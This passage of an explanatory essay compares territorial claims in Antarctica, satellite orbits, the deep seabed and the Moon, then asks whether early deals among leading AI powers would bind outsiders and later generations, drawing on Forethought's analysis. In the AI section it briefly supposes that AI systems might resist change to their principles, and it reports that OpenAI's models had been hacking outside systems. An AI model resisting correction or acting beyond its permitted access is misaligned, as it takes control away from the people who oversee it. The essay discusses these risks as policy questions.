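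Repetition may be the hardest part of Fabbri's experiment to carry over to claims on new territory. The students played 30 rounds with the same five people and saw after each round how often their group had fought. A convention could develop because players who fought too much soon learned that it left them worse off. They also had about the same chance as anyone else of being the holder next time, which gave them a reason to want holders respected. Spain and Portugal had something like this experience through a century of repeated disputes with each other. A government that expects only one race for an unreached place, and expects to lose it, has had no chance to learn this way and has little to gain from a rule that rewards whoever arrives first.

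## Present claims to places no one occupies: Antarctica, orbits, the seabed and the Moon

Governments and companies now have claims in Antarctica, in satellite orbits, on the deep seabed and on the Moon, where hardly anyone can settle. If the standard in the Clipperton award applied there, a state might gain full title to an empty place with a declaration and a short visit. Most states did not want that, and they have written separate rules for each place.

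### Antarctica

Between 1908 and the early 1940s, seven states claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Most of the claims are wedges that meet at the South Pole, drawn over ice that few people had crossed. The British, Argentine and Chilean wedges overlap. In February 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, on land that all three countries claimed.

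Other governments do not recognise any of the claims. The United States and Russia also say they have grounds to make their own claims, or what the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) calls a "basis of claim".

The seven claimants and five other states signed a treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. Under Article IV, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), no state gives up or weakens its claim by signing, and none has to recognise another's. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support a claim or count against one, and no state can make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Australia can therefore continue to claim 42% of the continent while the United States continues to reject that claim.

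Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty suspends the possession test among the parties. Under Max Huber's approach in the Palmas case, a claimant that neglected its sector could lose it to a rival that built stations there, so every claimant would have a reason to build more. Under the treaty, a station does not strengthen its owner's legal claim. Without needing a claimant's permission, China has built several stations in the area Australia claims, and the United States has kept one at the South Pole since the 1950s.

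The claimants still act like owners when doing so takes little effort. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its bases, where she gave birth in January 1978. Chile set up a village with a school. Britain issues stamps for the wedge it claims, and in 2012 it named part of it Queen Elizabeth Land, over Argentina's protest. These acts don't strengthen the claims legally while Article IV applies, but they please voters at home and might be useful if the treaty ever collapsed.

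Australia has had more success against Japanese whaling in the Antarctic by relying on a convention Japan had signed than by relying on its own territorial claim. In 2008 an Australian court ordered a Japanese company to stop killing whales in the sea off the territory Australia claims. Japan does not recognise the claim, and the company ignored the order. In 2015 the court fined the company a million Australian dollars for contempt, with no obvious means of collecting the money. Australia also took Japan to the International Court of Justice under a whaling convention that both countries had signed. Japan lost in 2014 and cancelled its next Antarctic hunt, though it went back a year later with a new programme.

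Nearly sixty states have joined the Antarctic Treaty. States that joined after the original signatories can vote at its meetings only while they do substantial research in Antarctica, such as running a station or sending an expedition. The treaty therefore makes a share in decisions, rather than land, depend on use. Malaysia spent much of the 1980s complaining at the United Nations that a small group of states was running the continent, but it joined the treaty in 2011.

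The parties to the Antarctic Treaty cannot bind states that have not joined it. In Article X they promise only to make "appropriate efforts", consistent with the United Nations Charter, to see that nobody acts against the treaty's principles.

It is hard to know how much Article IV has contributed to the lack of conflict over Antarctica since 1961, because the continent contains little that anyone could sell at a profit. In hawk–dove terms, the prize has been small and the losses from fighting over it would be large. The parties banned mining in a 1991 protocol, and from 2048 any state with a vote can call a conference to review it. If mining had become profitable by then, the claims would face a much harder test.

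### How a satellite filing gains priority

Two satellites that use the same frequency over the same area can drown out each other's signals. Governments deal with this through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency to which almost every state belongs. The ITU keeps a register of who may use which frequencies from which orbits, though it neither owns nor sells the orbits. A place in its queue is valuable.

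A company cannot file with the ITU directly, so it asks a government to file for it. The ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems* lists the stages as advance publication, coordination, notification and recording. For a large constellation, they work roughly like this:

1. The government describes the planned orbits and frequencies, and the ITU publishes the description so that other governments can see it.
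2. The government sends a request for coordination. The date on which the ITU receives the complete request fixes its place in the queue.
3. The government negotiates with those ahead of it whose systems might suffer interference. Anyone who files later for the same frequencies has to negotiate with it.
4. It notifies the ITU of the final frequencies, and the ITU records them in its Master International Frequency Register. Other states are then supposed to protect them from interference.
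5. The operator brings the frequencies into use by putting one satellite into one of the planned orbits, within seven years of the filing's receipt according to the FCC, the United States communications regulator.

Filing costs far less than building a satellite, so governments have often filed for systems that nobody was ready to build. Engineers call these "paper satellites". Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) describes how governments and companies have used them to hold scarce positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. The holder can keep a position for a future national programme, or sell or lease it to someone who has a satellite but no priority.

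Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about a hundred thousand people, filed for sixteen geostationary positions in the late 1980s. Established operators objected, and Tonga kept about six, which it leased out. When an Indonesian company put a satellite into one of them in the early 1990s, the two governments settled the dispute between themselves. Tonga had no satellites, but its filings had secured positions that others would bargain over.

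In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, Colombia, Kenya, Indonesia and several other equatorial states claimed outright the stretches of geostationary orbit above their countries as territory. No space power accepted this, and satellites continued to occupy those positions without the states' permission. The claim depended on outsiders agreeing to a rule that would only disadvantage them, whereas Tonga's claim was worth money because it came through a procedure that other states also relied on.

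Priority in low orbit can be valuable too. OneWeb, a London company, went bankrupt in 2020 with 74 of its planned 648 satellites in orbit. The British government and an Indian company each paid $500 million to rescue it, and many analysts thought its place in the ITU queue was among its most valuable assets.

### The milestones, and one constellation that misses them

The seven-year rule worked poorly for constellations, since an operator could launch one satellite and keep priority for thousands. In 2019 the ITU's member states added deployment milestones for constellations in the most sought-after frequency bands. An operator must have 10% of its satellites in orbit within nine years of filing, half within 12 years and all within 14. It must report its progress within 30 days after each deadline, according to an ITU timetable.

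If an operator misses a milestone, the ITU cuts the recorded size of its system to ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the first milestone, twice the number at the second, or the actual number at the third.

The table uses China's CTC-1 constellation as an example. China filed for it in late December 2025, with 96,714 satellites in 3,660 orbital planes, according to ISS Tracker's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites*. The table assumes that the milestones apply to all of CTC-1's frequencies. Its last two columns show a hypothetical operator that makes a fair effort but falls far short.

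| Deadline | Satellites needed to keep the full filing | Satellites in orbit (invented) | Size the ITU would then record |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2032 | 1 | 1 | 96,714 |
| End of 2034 | 9,672 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| End of 2037 | 48,357 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| End of 2039 | 96,714 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

Until the end of 2034 this operator has priority for nearly 97,000 satellites, and for the first seven years it needs none in orbit. A rival that wanted to start in 2029 would have to negotiate with the operator over satellites that existed only in a database. By the end of 2039 the operator has priority only for satellites that exist. To keep the whole filing, it would need to launch about 66 satellites a day during the last two years.

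The ITU's members have set specific deadlines, whereas the older law on inchoate title left "reasonable time" undefined. These deadlines are generous but much stricter than anything in the Berlin Act of 1885.

### The filings of 2025 and 2026

Published figures for China's filings differ, mainly because they count different things. CTC-1 and CTC-2 are the same size and together total 193,428 satellites. Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, puts all of China's filings in the last week of December 2025 at about 203,000. Forrester (2026), in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*, presents 244,000 as a single filing. TechNews' *申報 24.4 萬顆衛星、在軌僅千餘顆，中國遭批頻譜囤積* (2026) gives that figure as the total for all of China's low-orbit communications filings, which is more plausible because China had already filed for several constellations of ten thousand or more satellites.

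Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021, which is more than CTC-1 and CTC-2 include. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, nevertheless described those two as the largest constellation filings on record.

TechNews counted between 1,300 and 1,900 Chinese satellites in orbit, so CTC-1 alone would need at least five times as many by its first milestone. Hill reports in *Weekly Wrap* that the institute behind the two filings registered in China only on 30 December 2025 and has no website. Grey concludes that the filing is a strategic move and not a plan to launch soon. That is probably right for the full number of satellites, but a government that expects to want some large constellation in the 2030s has good reason to file early and decide the details later.

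American companies have made equally extreme requests. On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved a SpaceX plan for up to one million satellites that would serve as data centres in orbit (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% by November 2035, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040, the same timetable as the ITU's. The FCC granted part of the application and deferred another part (EconoTimes, 2026, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*). In July SpaceX had also applied for a separate constellation of 100,000 communications satellites (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*).

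Companies had filed for about 1.7 million satellites by July 2026, according to *1.7 Million Satellites* (Canales, 2026). That was more than a hundred times the number then in orbit, which was between 14,500 and 16,200, depending on who was counting.

SpaceX's million-satellite plan is an unusual claim because the company asked for so little priority. According to the FCC's notice of the application, SpaceX wanted to use its radio frequencies on a "non-interference, unprotected" basis, which means it must not disturb other users and cannot complain if they disturb it. The satellites would mostly communicate by laser, which needs no place in the ITU's queue. Anything like a territorial advantage would come from filling a few useful altitudes with so many satellites that others could not safely operate there.

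Phenomenal World sees this as enclosure, in which the first firm to occupy a scarce orbit gains an advantage that others can hardly reverse. It reports that SpaceX's Starlink had over 10,700 satellites in low orbit by July 2026, about 65% of all active satellites. SpaceX's defenders could answer that satellites in low orbit last only about five years and that no rule stops a rival from launching. This is a good answer to a charge of legal ownership, but a rival also needs rockets, and SpaceX launches most of the world's satellites.

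Governments mostly respect the ITU queue, although the ITU cannot force them to. Interference hurts both sides, and nearly every government with satellites is ahead of some rivals in the queue and behind others, so it has something to lose if governments stop respecting priority. The students in Fabbri's experiment were in a similar position.

The ITU has had less success where one side has little to lose. Its radio board has repeatedly supported Iran's complaint that Starlink terminals operate in the country without permission, but people there have kept using them.

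### Two licensing systems on the seabed

The floor of the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii holds huge numbers of potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The area, called the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, is outside any country's waters. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state can claim any part of the international seabed, and the minerals there belong to mankind as a whole. About 170 parties have joined the convention, but the United States has not.

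The convention's members created the International Seabed Authority, in Jamaica, to issue contracts. A company needs a member state to sponsor it. An exploration contract lasts fifteen years and gives the company the sole right to explore a block of seabed for one type of mineral. The company must carry out a programme of work and report on it every year.

A company from a rich country must normally propose two sites of equal estimated value, and the Authority chooses one to hold back for developing countries. Since the company does not know which site it will keep, it has little to gain by putting all the good ground in one of them. This at least reserves a share for latecomers, which neither the Tordesillas treaty nor the ITU's queue did. (The ITU's members have separately set aside some geostationary positions for every country, whether or not it has a satellite.)

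Contractors can keep their blocks for a long time without mining. No one can yet require them to start, because the Authority's members have not agreed on rules for commercial mining. They failed again at a council meeting in July 2026, where they also extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

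The United States has its own system under a 1980 law, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. In that law, Congress disclaimed any sovereignty over the seabed and treated mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. NOAA granted exploration licences in 1984 and has renewed two of them for decades, but no mining has taken place.

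On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences and permits under this law. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary. The company already had interests in exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The head of the Authority and China both objected to the American plan.

Applications to the United States then multiplied. By October 2026, companies had sought or obtained American rights to parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone equal to about half the area the Authority has designated for mining, according to a Mongabay analysis in The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). Some of the American blocks overlap blocks that the Authority has contracted to others or reserved for developing countries, and some overlap each other.

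NOAA has certified The Metals Company's exploration application, a step before a licence. Conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September 2026, alleging that NOAA had not let the public see the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision on both its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December. Nobody has started commercial mining on the deep seabed.

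The American leases that made headlines in November are different because they cover seabed in federal waters, where other states accept that the minerals are America's to lease. In *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026), Tomassoni describes a company's bid of 6 million dollars for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre.

The United States never joined the convention, so whether it must respect the Authority's rules depends on customary law. Many members hold that the ban on claiming the seabed has become customary law. The United States has a respectable case that it isn't bound, because American governments have resisted that conclusion since before the convention was signed, and a state that objects to a custom from the start is usually not bound by it.

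But a good case for being free to mine does not give a company the right to keep others away. Under the 1980 law, an American licence excludes only other Americans and companies from countries that have agreed to recognise it. A Chinese contractor with a block from the Authority could work in the same place without breaking any rule that China has accepted. Henry VII's 1496 patent to John Cabot had the same limit, since it could authorise Englishmen to cross the ocean but could not bind Spain.

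Members of the convention have also promised not to recognise seabed rights that anyone acquires outside it. If they kept that promise strictly, they would keep the metal out of their ports and smelters. The Metals Company has planned to process its first minerals in Japan, which is a member. American claims may therefore depend on whether governments like Japan's treat the cargo as lawful and whether any navy will protect a mining ship from a rival in an overlapping block, though neither has happened yet.

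### The Moon and the ban on appropriation

The Outer Space Treaty came into force in 1967, two years before anyone stood on the Moon. More than 110 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Under Article II, the Moon and the rest of outer space are "not subject to national appropriation" by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. This rules out both of the usual routes to title, so a state gains no title by planting a flag or by running a base for fifty years.

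It is less certain what people can take away. Diplomats tried to settle this in the Moon Agreement of 1979 by making lunar resources the common heritage of mankind. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* notes that the biggest space powers did not join. Saudi Arabia did, but after signing the rival US-led Artemis Accords it withdrew, effective January 2024.

A 2015 American law allows citizens to own and sell resources they recover in space. In the same law, Congress stated that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws.

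In October 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon. The signatories agree that extracting resources is not inherently an appropriation under Article II. They also plan to declare safety zones where their operations could cause or suffer harmful interference, and others would consult the declaring state before entering. A zone should be no larger than the operation reasonably needs and should end when the operation does. The signatories also promise to respect free access to all parts of the Moon.

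The accords are political promises rather than a treaty, so they do not legally bind even the states that signed them. More than fifty states had signed by 2025, including India, Japan and most of western Europe. China and Russia have not signed and are planning their own lunar base with other partners. Thailand has both signed the accords and joined the Chinese-Russian project.

### Are safety zones territory under another name?

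Critics believe that the accords let a few states gain through practice what Article II forbids. In 2020 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Russia's space agency, compared the American plan to the invasion of Iraq. A better argument is that owning land largely means being able to take what is in it and keep other people off. A state that mines a deposit inside a zone that others avoid can largely do both, even if it doesn't claim to own the land.

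Defenders of resource rights compare mining to fishing, in which fishers own their catch even though their country does not own the sea. Governments have treated Moon rocks this way for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept the rocks they brought back and exchanged some of them, China has kept its own since 2020, and no state seriously claimed that the rocks still belonged to everyone.

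The fishing argument seems sound as a reading of Article II, but it is less reassuring about what would happen in practice. Unlike fish, a patch of ice in a lunar crater doesn't move or breed, so a company that removes it has used up the site. The company also has a reason to hurry, like the fishermen in Lueck's example.

The case for safety zones starts from Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to have due regard for each other's activities and to consult before causing harmful interference. A landing rocket throws dust and gravel at great speed across the Moon's airless surface, so warning people away from a working crew is ordinary courtesy. Ships already keep 500 metres away from oil platforms, and no one takes this to mean that the platform's owner owns the surrounding water.

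The effect of a keep-out zone depends on its size and how long it lasts. NASA has asked visitors to land at least two kilometres from the Apollo 11 site. A circle of that radius covers about 12.6 square kilometres, which is trivial on most of the Moon. But near the south pole, the few ridges that get sunlight for most of the year are only a few hundred metres wide in places. A circle of the same size around a solar power station there could cover the whole of the best ridge. The astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a state might hold one of these ridges by placing a simple solar telescope on it, since others could not approach the telescope without disturbing it.

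A zone of this sort would still differ from territory because its justification would end when the holder stopped operating there. But it could be permanent in practice if the operation was a base that nobody intended to close.

States that have not signed the Artemis Accords have no duty to respect a safety zone as such, but the 1967 Outer Space Treaty still requires due regard and consultation. China could therefore reject an American zone but would still have to consult before landing a rocket next to an American crew. If other states stay out of such zones for years without objecting, lawyers may eventually call that acquiescence, so a government that opposes the zones has reason to protest early.

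NASA has tried to create a precedent for sales of lunar resources. In December 2020 it agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, one of which asked for a dollar. The companies would collect the soil and transfer ownership to NASA on the Moon. NASA had little scientific use for the samples and mainly wanted to show that a sale was possible. Landers from ispace, a Japanese company in the scheme, crashed in 2023 and 2025.

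American officials have meanwhile worried about zones that other countries might declare. In the summer of 2025 NASA's acting head ordered the agency to speed up work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon, warning that the first country to put one there could declare a "keep-out zone" that would hamper American plans. In December 2025 President Trump set targets of returning Americans to the Moon by 2028 and starting a permanent outpost by 2030. China hopes to land its own astronauts by 2030, and both countries are interested in the south pole.

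## Whether an early agreement among AI leaders would bind others

While they compete to reach the Moon, the United States and China have begun to make agreements about AI. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits, and a communication channel for serious incidents. It is not clear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

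Six American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed a one-page accord on AI safety at the White House on 29 September. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding".

None of these agreements divides anything. Some people who expect an intelligence explosion think the leading powers should go much further and agree in advance how to share the resources and power it would bring. No government has made a deal like that, so the evidence on whether it would hold is mostly argument. Models can show what follows from their assumptions, and older treaties can show how similar promises fared, but neither can show how governments would behave with technology that nobody has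 built.

### The comparison with Tordesillas

In 2026 a writer on an online forum compared the approach of advanced AI to the hurried division of 1494. The writer fears that whoever leads in AI will settle much larger questions in the same way, perhaps in 15 days instead of 15 months. The people deciding would know very little and might hold moral views they would later regret, yet their decisions could last indefinitely. The writer cites the fact that Brazilians still speak Portuguese as a sign of how long such decisions last.

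The comparison with Tordesillas is right about how hastily and ignorantly the decision was made, but much weaker on how long it lasted. France and England never accepted the treaty's line, and Portugal's own settlers ignored it. Cuiabá was in Spain's half, but people speak Portuguese there because Portuguese gold-seekers went there. The treaty still helped keep Spain off the Brazilian coast after 1500, which gave Portugal its start in Brazil.

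So a hasty treaty among AI leaders would be most dangerous if they could keep everyone else out, which the two crowns could not do. The forum writer also suggests that early decisions could last through the "constitutions" that AI companies already publish to set out how their models should behave. If AI systems come to resist change, or help to design their successors, the early wording could persist inside the systems. Tordesillas had nothing like this, because a captain who disliked the line could sail across it.

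The writer proposes drafting good principles now, so that negotiators in a hurry have something to copy. The first Geneva Convention, on the treatment of wounded soldiers, grew out of a Swiss businessman's book about a battlefield. Draft principles can serve as one of Schelling's focal points. They bind nobody, but outsiders may adopt them because they agree with them. Outsiders had no such reason to accept the Tordesillas line, which was drawn for Spain and Portugal.

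### Why some chances close early

Governments might agree on better terms if they wait for advice from superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, but Forethought argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some opportunities will be gone by then. Treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and AI may not speed up the negotiators by much. Governments are also setting precedents now, for example on autonomous weapons. Forethought expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

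Its other example is the agreement to share power. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of it, but that would no longer be true of both once one of them had won.

The argument about precedents is weaker than the one about sharing power. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted, but for most of that time nobody could profitably take anything from the Moon. France also expected little from undiscovered lands when it offered in 1544 to stay out of them. Governments readily give up things they don't yet want, but they may not keep those promises once they want them.

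### The arithmetic of sharing

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, makes the case for sharing with an invented example. Two powers each hold 10 units of resources, and they have equal chances of being the one that gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. They can instead agree now that each will get 5,000.

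Moorhouse assumes that both powers have logarithmic utility, which means that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. One unit then has a value of 0, 10 units a value of 1, 100 units a value of 2, and 10,000 units a value of 4. The gamble is worth:

½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

That is the value of having 100 units for certain, so each power should accept any guaranteed share above 100. The deal gives each of them 5,000. Together they need only 200 units to be as well off as without a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over.

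If one power's chance of winning is p, the smallest guaranteed share it should accept is 10 to the power 4p. The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader should accept | Least the other power should accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
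| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split suits both powers as long as the leader's chance is below about 92%. Above that, a deal is still possible, but the leader will want most of the resources.

A power with a 20% chance should not wait in case its luck improves, because waiting lowers the average surplus. Suppose that news next year will move the leader's chance from 80% to either 95% or 65%, with equal probability. The surplus will then be either 3,689 or 9,577, an average of 6,633, compared with 8,409 today. The loss from bad news is bigger than the gain from good news. Moorhouse shows that this is true from any starting odds, so long as both sides already use all the information they have.

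The leader may still want to wait. If the two powers always divide the surplus equally, the leader in this example gets 5,789 units by signing now, but it values waiting as much as about 6,500 guaranteed units. The other power values waiting at only about 2,980, so both could do better than waiting by signing today for 6,700 units to the leader and 3,300 to the other power.

These results depend heavily on how much the two powers dislike risk. The gamble yields 5,000.5 units on average, slightly more than the deal, so a government that cared only about the average would gain nothing by sharing. One that mainly wanted to beat its rival might regard an even split as a failure. Nobody knows whether governments value resources logarithmically. The results also depend on the loser's fallback of 1 unit. If the loser could expect to keep 1,000, the gamble would be worth as much to each side as a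 guaranteed 3,162 units, and the case for sharing would be much weaker.

Moorhouse's example assumes that the powers agree on the odds, but rivals are often overconfident. Even if each power believed it had a 90% chance of winning, though, it would still prefer 5,000 guaranteed units to the gamble.

### When breaking the deal pays

Suppose the two powers agree to take 5,000 units each, and one of them later pulls far ahead. Breaking the deal would give it 10,000 units if it succeeded and 1 if it failed. On the same assumptions, this is worthwhile only if the leading power is more than about 92% sure of success. Few rulers could be that sure, so a dislike of risk helps to preserve the deal as well as to create it.

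But a power that is far enough ahead may have little to fear from trying to break the deal and failing. If failure would still leave it with 1,000 units, a 70% chance of success is enough to make breaking the deal worthwhile. Sanctions and a bad reputation would not deter a government that expected to dominate everyone who might punish it. Spain and Portugal mostly kept their promises where the other could respond, but nobody could respond to a power with a decisive advantage.

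The Forethought paper considers several ways to prevent this. The two powers could grow in step, keeping roughly the balance they started with, and each would retaliate against small violations before they became large ones. In another invented example, cooperation is worth 3 a year to each power. A power that cheats gets 5 in the first year and then 1 a year for ever, because the other side retaliates. Cooperation is the better choice for any power that values next year more than half as much as this year. If the other side could no longer retaliate, cheating would bring 5 every year and would be the better choice however much a power valued the future.

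Balanced growth therefore works only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single act of cheating can be decisive. The United States and the Soviet Union managed something similar with nuclear missiles, which they could count from satellites. They also limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. AI is harder to count than missiles, and Moorhouse accepts that one side might build up the crucial technology in secret.

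A more modest deal would cover only the resources both sides expect to use in the next 20 years or so, and then they would negotiate again. Agreements with a built-in review are easier to sign, and Moorhouse thinks a provision for review after 30 years may have made the Antarctic Treaty possible. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes a similar approach at Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members signed interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later.

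With AI, however, both powers would race to be stronger by the next negotiation, and the one that succeeded would set the terms. If the balance of power changed quickly, a 20-year deal might expire just when the weaker side needed its protection.

Each power could also use AI to bind itself to the agreement. It might hand some military decisions to a system that would punish a violation even when punishment no longer served any purpose, much as the Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Or it could install a system that would damage its own side if its leaders broke the agreement. Either commitment would be hard to prove to the other side, because an inspector would have to confirm that the system does what its owner claims and that the owner is not hiding a second one.

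Finally, the two powers could build an enforcer together, such as a jointly designed military controlled by AI systems that follow only the treaty. They could also merge some functions, as European countries did with trade and currency, or develop the most advanced AI as a single project. Governments have never built a world police force, partly because everyone would try to take control of it. Moorhouse hopes that AI enforcers could be tamper-proof and easy to check, but nobody can yet promise that. The American accord of September 2026 came after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and after OpenAI's models had been hacking outside systems.

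Moorhouse is unsure whether such a deal could be enforced, but is more hopeful than not, and adds that the powers could combine several of these methods. Balanced growth has the best record of the four, although it depends on AI programmes being visible. The two methods that rely on AI for enforcement could in theory bind a much stronger leader, but both sides would have to trust AI systems with their survival before anyone had tested those systems in that role.

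### Deals between individuals, and the risk of deciding too soon

Private individuals could also make early deals. In one of the Forethought paper's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if AI makes the world very rich and 10 if it does not. The two outcomes are equally likely. Bob dislikes risk and Annie doesn't mind it, so Bob promises Annie 30 units in the rich world and she promises him 8 in the poor one. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66. For Bob, the uncertain outcome was worth as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units before the deal, and is worth as much as 35.5 after it.

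People could also bet on moral questions. Someone who would value resources far more if a certain moral theory were true could agree to receive more if it is true and give up some if it is false. An AI system that both parties trusted might eventually decide who had won.

Courts could enforce some private deals, but common-law courts generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that does not exist yet. If stars or sunlight went to citizens as a windfall, courts might not enforce an earlier promise to share it.

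The main argument against all these deals is that people would make enormous decisions before understanding them. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse suggests tests of understanding, ways to cancel badly misjudged deals, and a cap, perhaps 10%, on how much of their future resources people could commit. A cap looks the most reliable because it limits the damage without anyone having to judge who is wise.

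Readers who replied to Forethought and finm's forum summary of the paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), proposed other kinds of agreement. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested settling only the general principles of exchange and letting wiser people work out the terms later. OscarD feared that two rival camps spreading through space might threaten or fight each other, and preferred that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together. Michael Dickens argued that if the two countries could cooperate that well, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was a broad consensus that it was safe.

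Dickens's objection is strong because a deal to share the gains does not address the danger that neither government would control what it had built. But such a deal could make a slower pace easier to agree on, since a government sure of its share would have less reason to rush.

### Third states

A treaty between the United States and China would create no duties for India or France without their consent, under the same rule that protected outsiders from Tordesillas. The Forethought paper says little about outsiders beyond the claim that "nobody else is hurt". That claim is nearly true in the paper's example, which assumes that one of the two powers will end up with almost everything whether or not they sign. It would be false if neither power could have pulled so far ahead without the deal, because other countries might then have kept much of the 10,000 units that the two powers were dividing.

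A third country might still prefer two dominant powers to one, because it could play them off against each other. But some of the safeguards would be dangerous for it. Two powers that promised to grow at the same pace would have to stop any outsider from overtaking them, or abandon the promise. An enforcer strong enough to restrain the United States or China could also force its rules on every other country, including those that had not signed. Those countries would then obey because they were forced to, and Spain and Portugal could compel such obedience only in some places.

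Some outsiders would have bargaining power at first. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are each essential or nearly essential to making advanced chips, and new factories take a long time to build. Forethought expects this to give them substantial influence early in an intelligence explosion. A country in that position would do well to object to a two-power deal immediately and ask for a share, because its influence may fade once the leaders can make everything themselves. A country with nothing the leaders needed could also protest, but it would have little to offer in exchange for a concession.

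### Companies outside the deal

Treaties bind governments, so a company normally becomes subject to one only when its own government passes laws to carry it out. The White House accord is even narrower. It covers only the six firms that signed it, so a Chinese laboratory or a new American one has no obligations under it.

If the companies that sign an agreement slow down, those outside it can catch up. Anthropic said that a pause by one company would mainly shift leadership to others, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued in an essay that if all companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

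ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of agreement with rival governments that Amodei later proposed. Banning a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Amodei defends the speed limit by arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little advantage. If he is right, the signatories could tolerate a few outsiders, who would gain little ground on them. A complete halt would need almost everyone to join, since a single serious project that continued could take the lead.

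A company might also take the lead in AI. A deal between two governments would then divide power that neither held, unless they could still control the company.

### Later generations

In law, a treaty binds a state and not just the government that signed it, so later generations inherit its duties. They can usually end it by agreement, as Spain and Portugal did in 1750 when they cancelled the Tordesillas line. That might not be possible if AI systems enforced the treaty. Forethought warns that two countries could set up "treaty bots" to enforce their agreement indefinitely, even if both came to regret it.

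A later generation could therefore be bound more tightly than any outsider alive at the time of signing. Unlike a foreign government, people not yet born cannot protest, bargain or build their own AI.

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. In a letter to James Madison, he argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Forethought similarly proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period unless people renew them. The period could be measured in years or, since AI may make a single year very eventful, in the amount of computation done. Expiry would protect later generations but weaken the agreement for the first one, because each renewal would give the stronger side a chance to demand more.

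### Limits on claims in space

Another approach is to agree to leave resources alone for now instead of dividing them. Forethought has suggested an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least temporarily or without wide approval. People would then have time to decide, with the help of advanced AI, how to govern such settlement before it begins.

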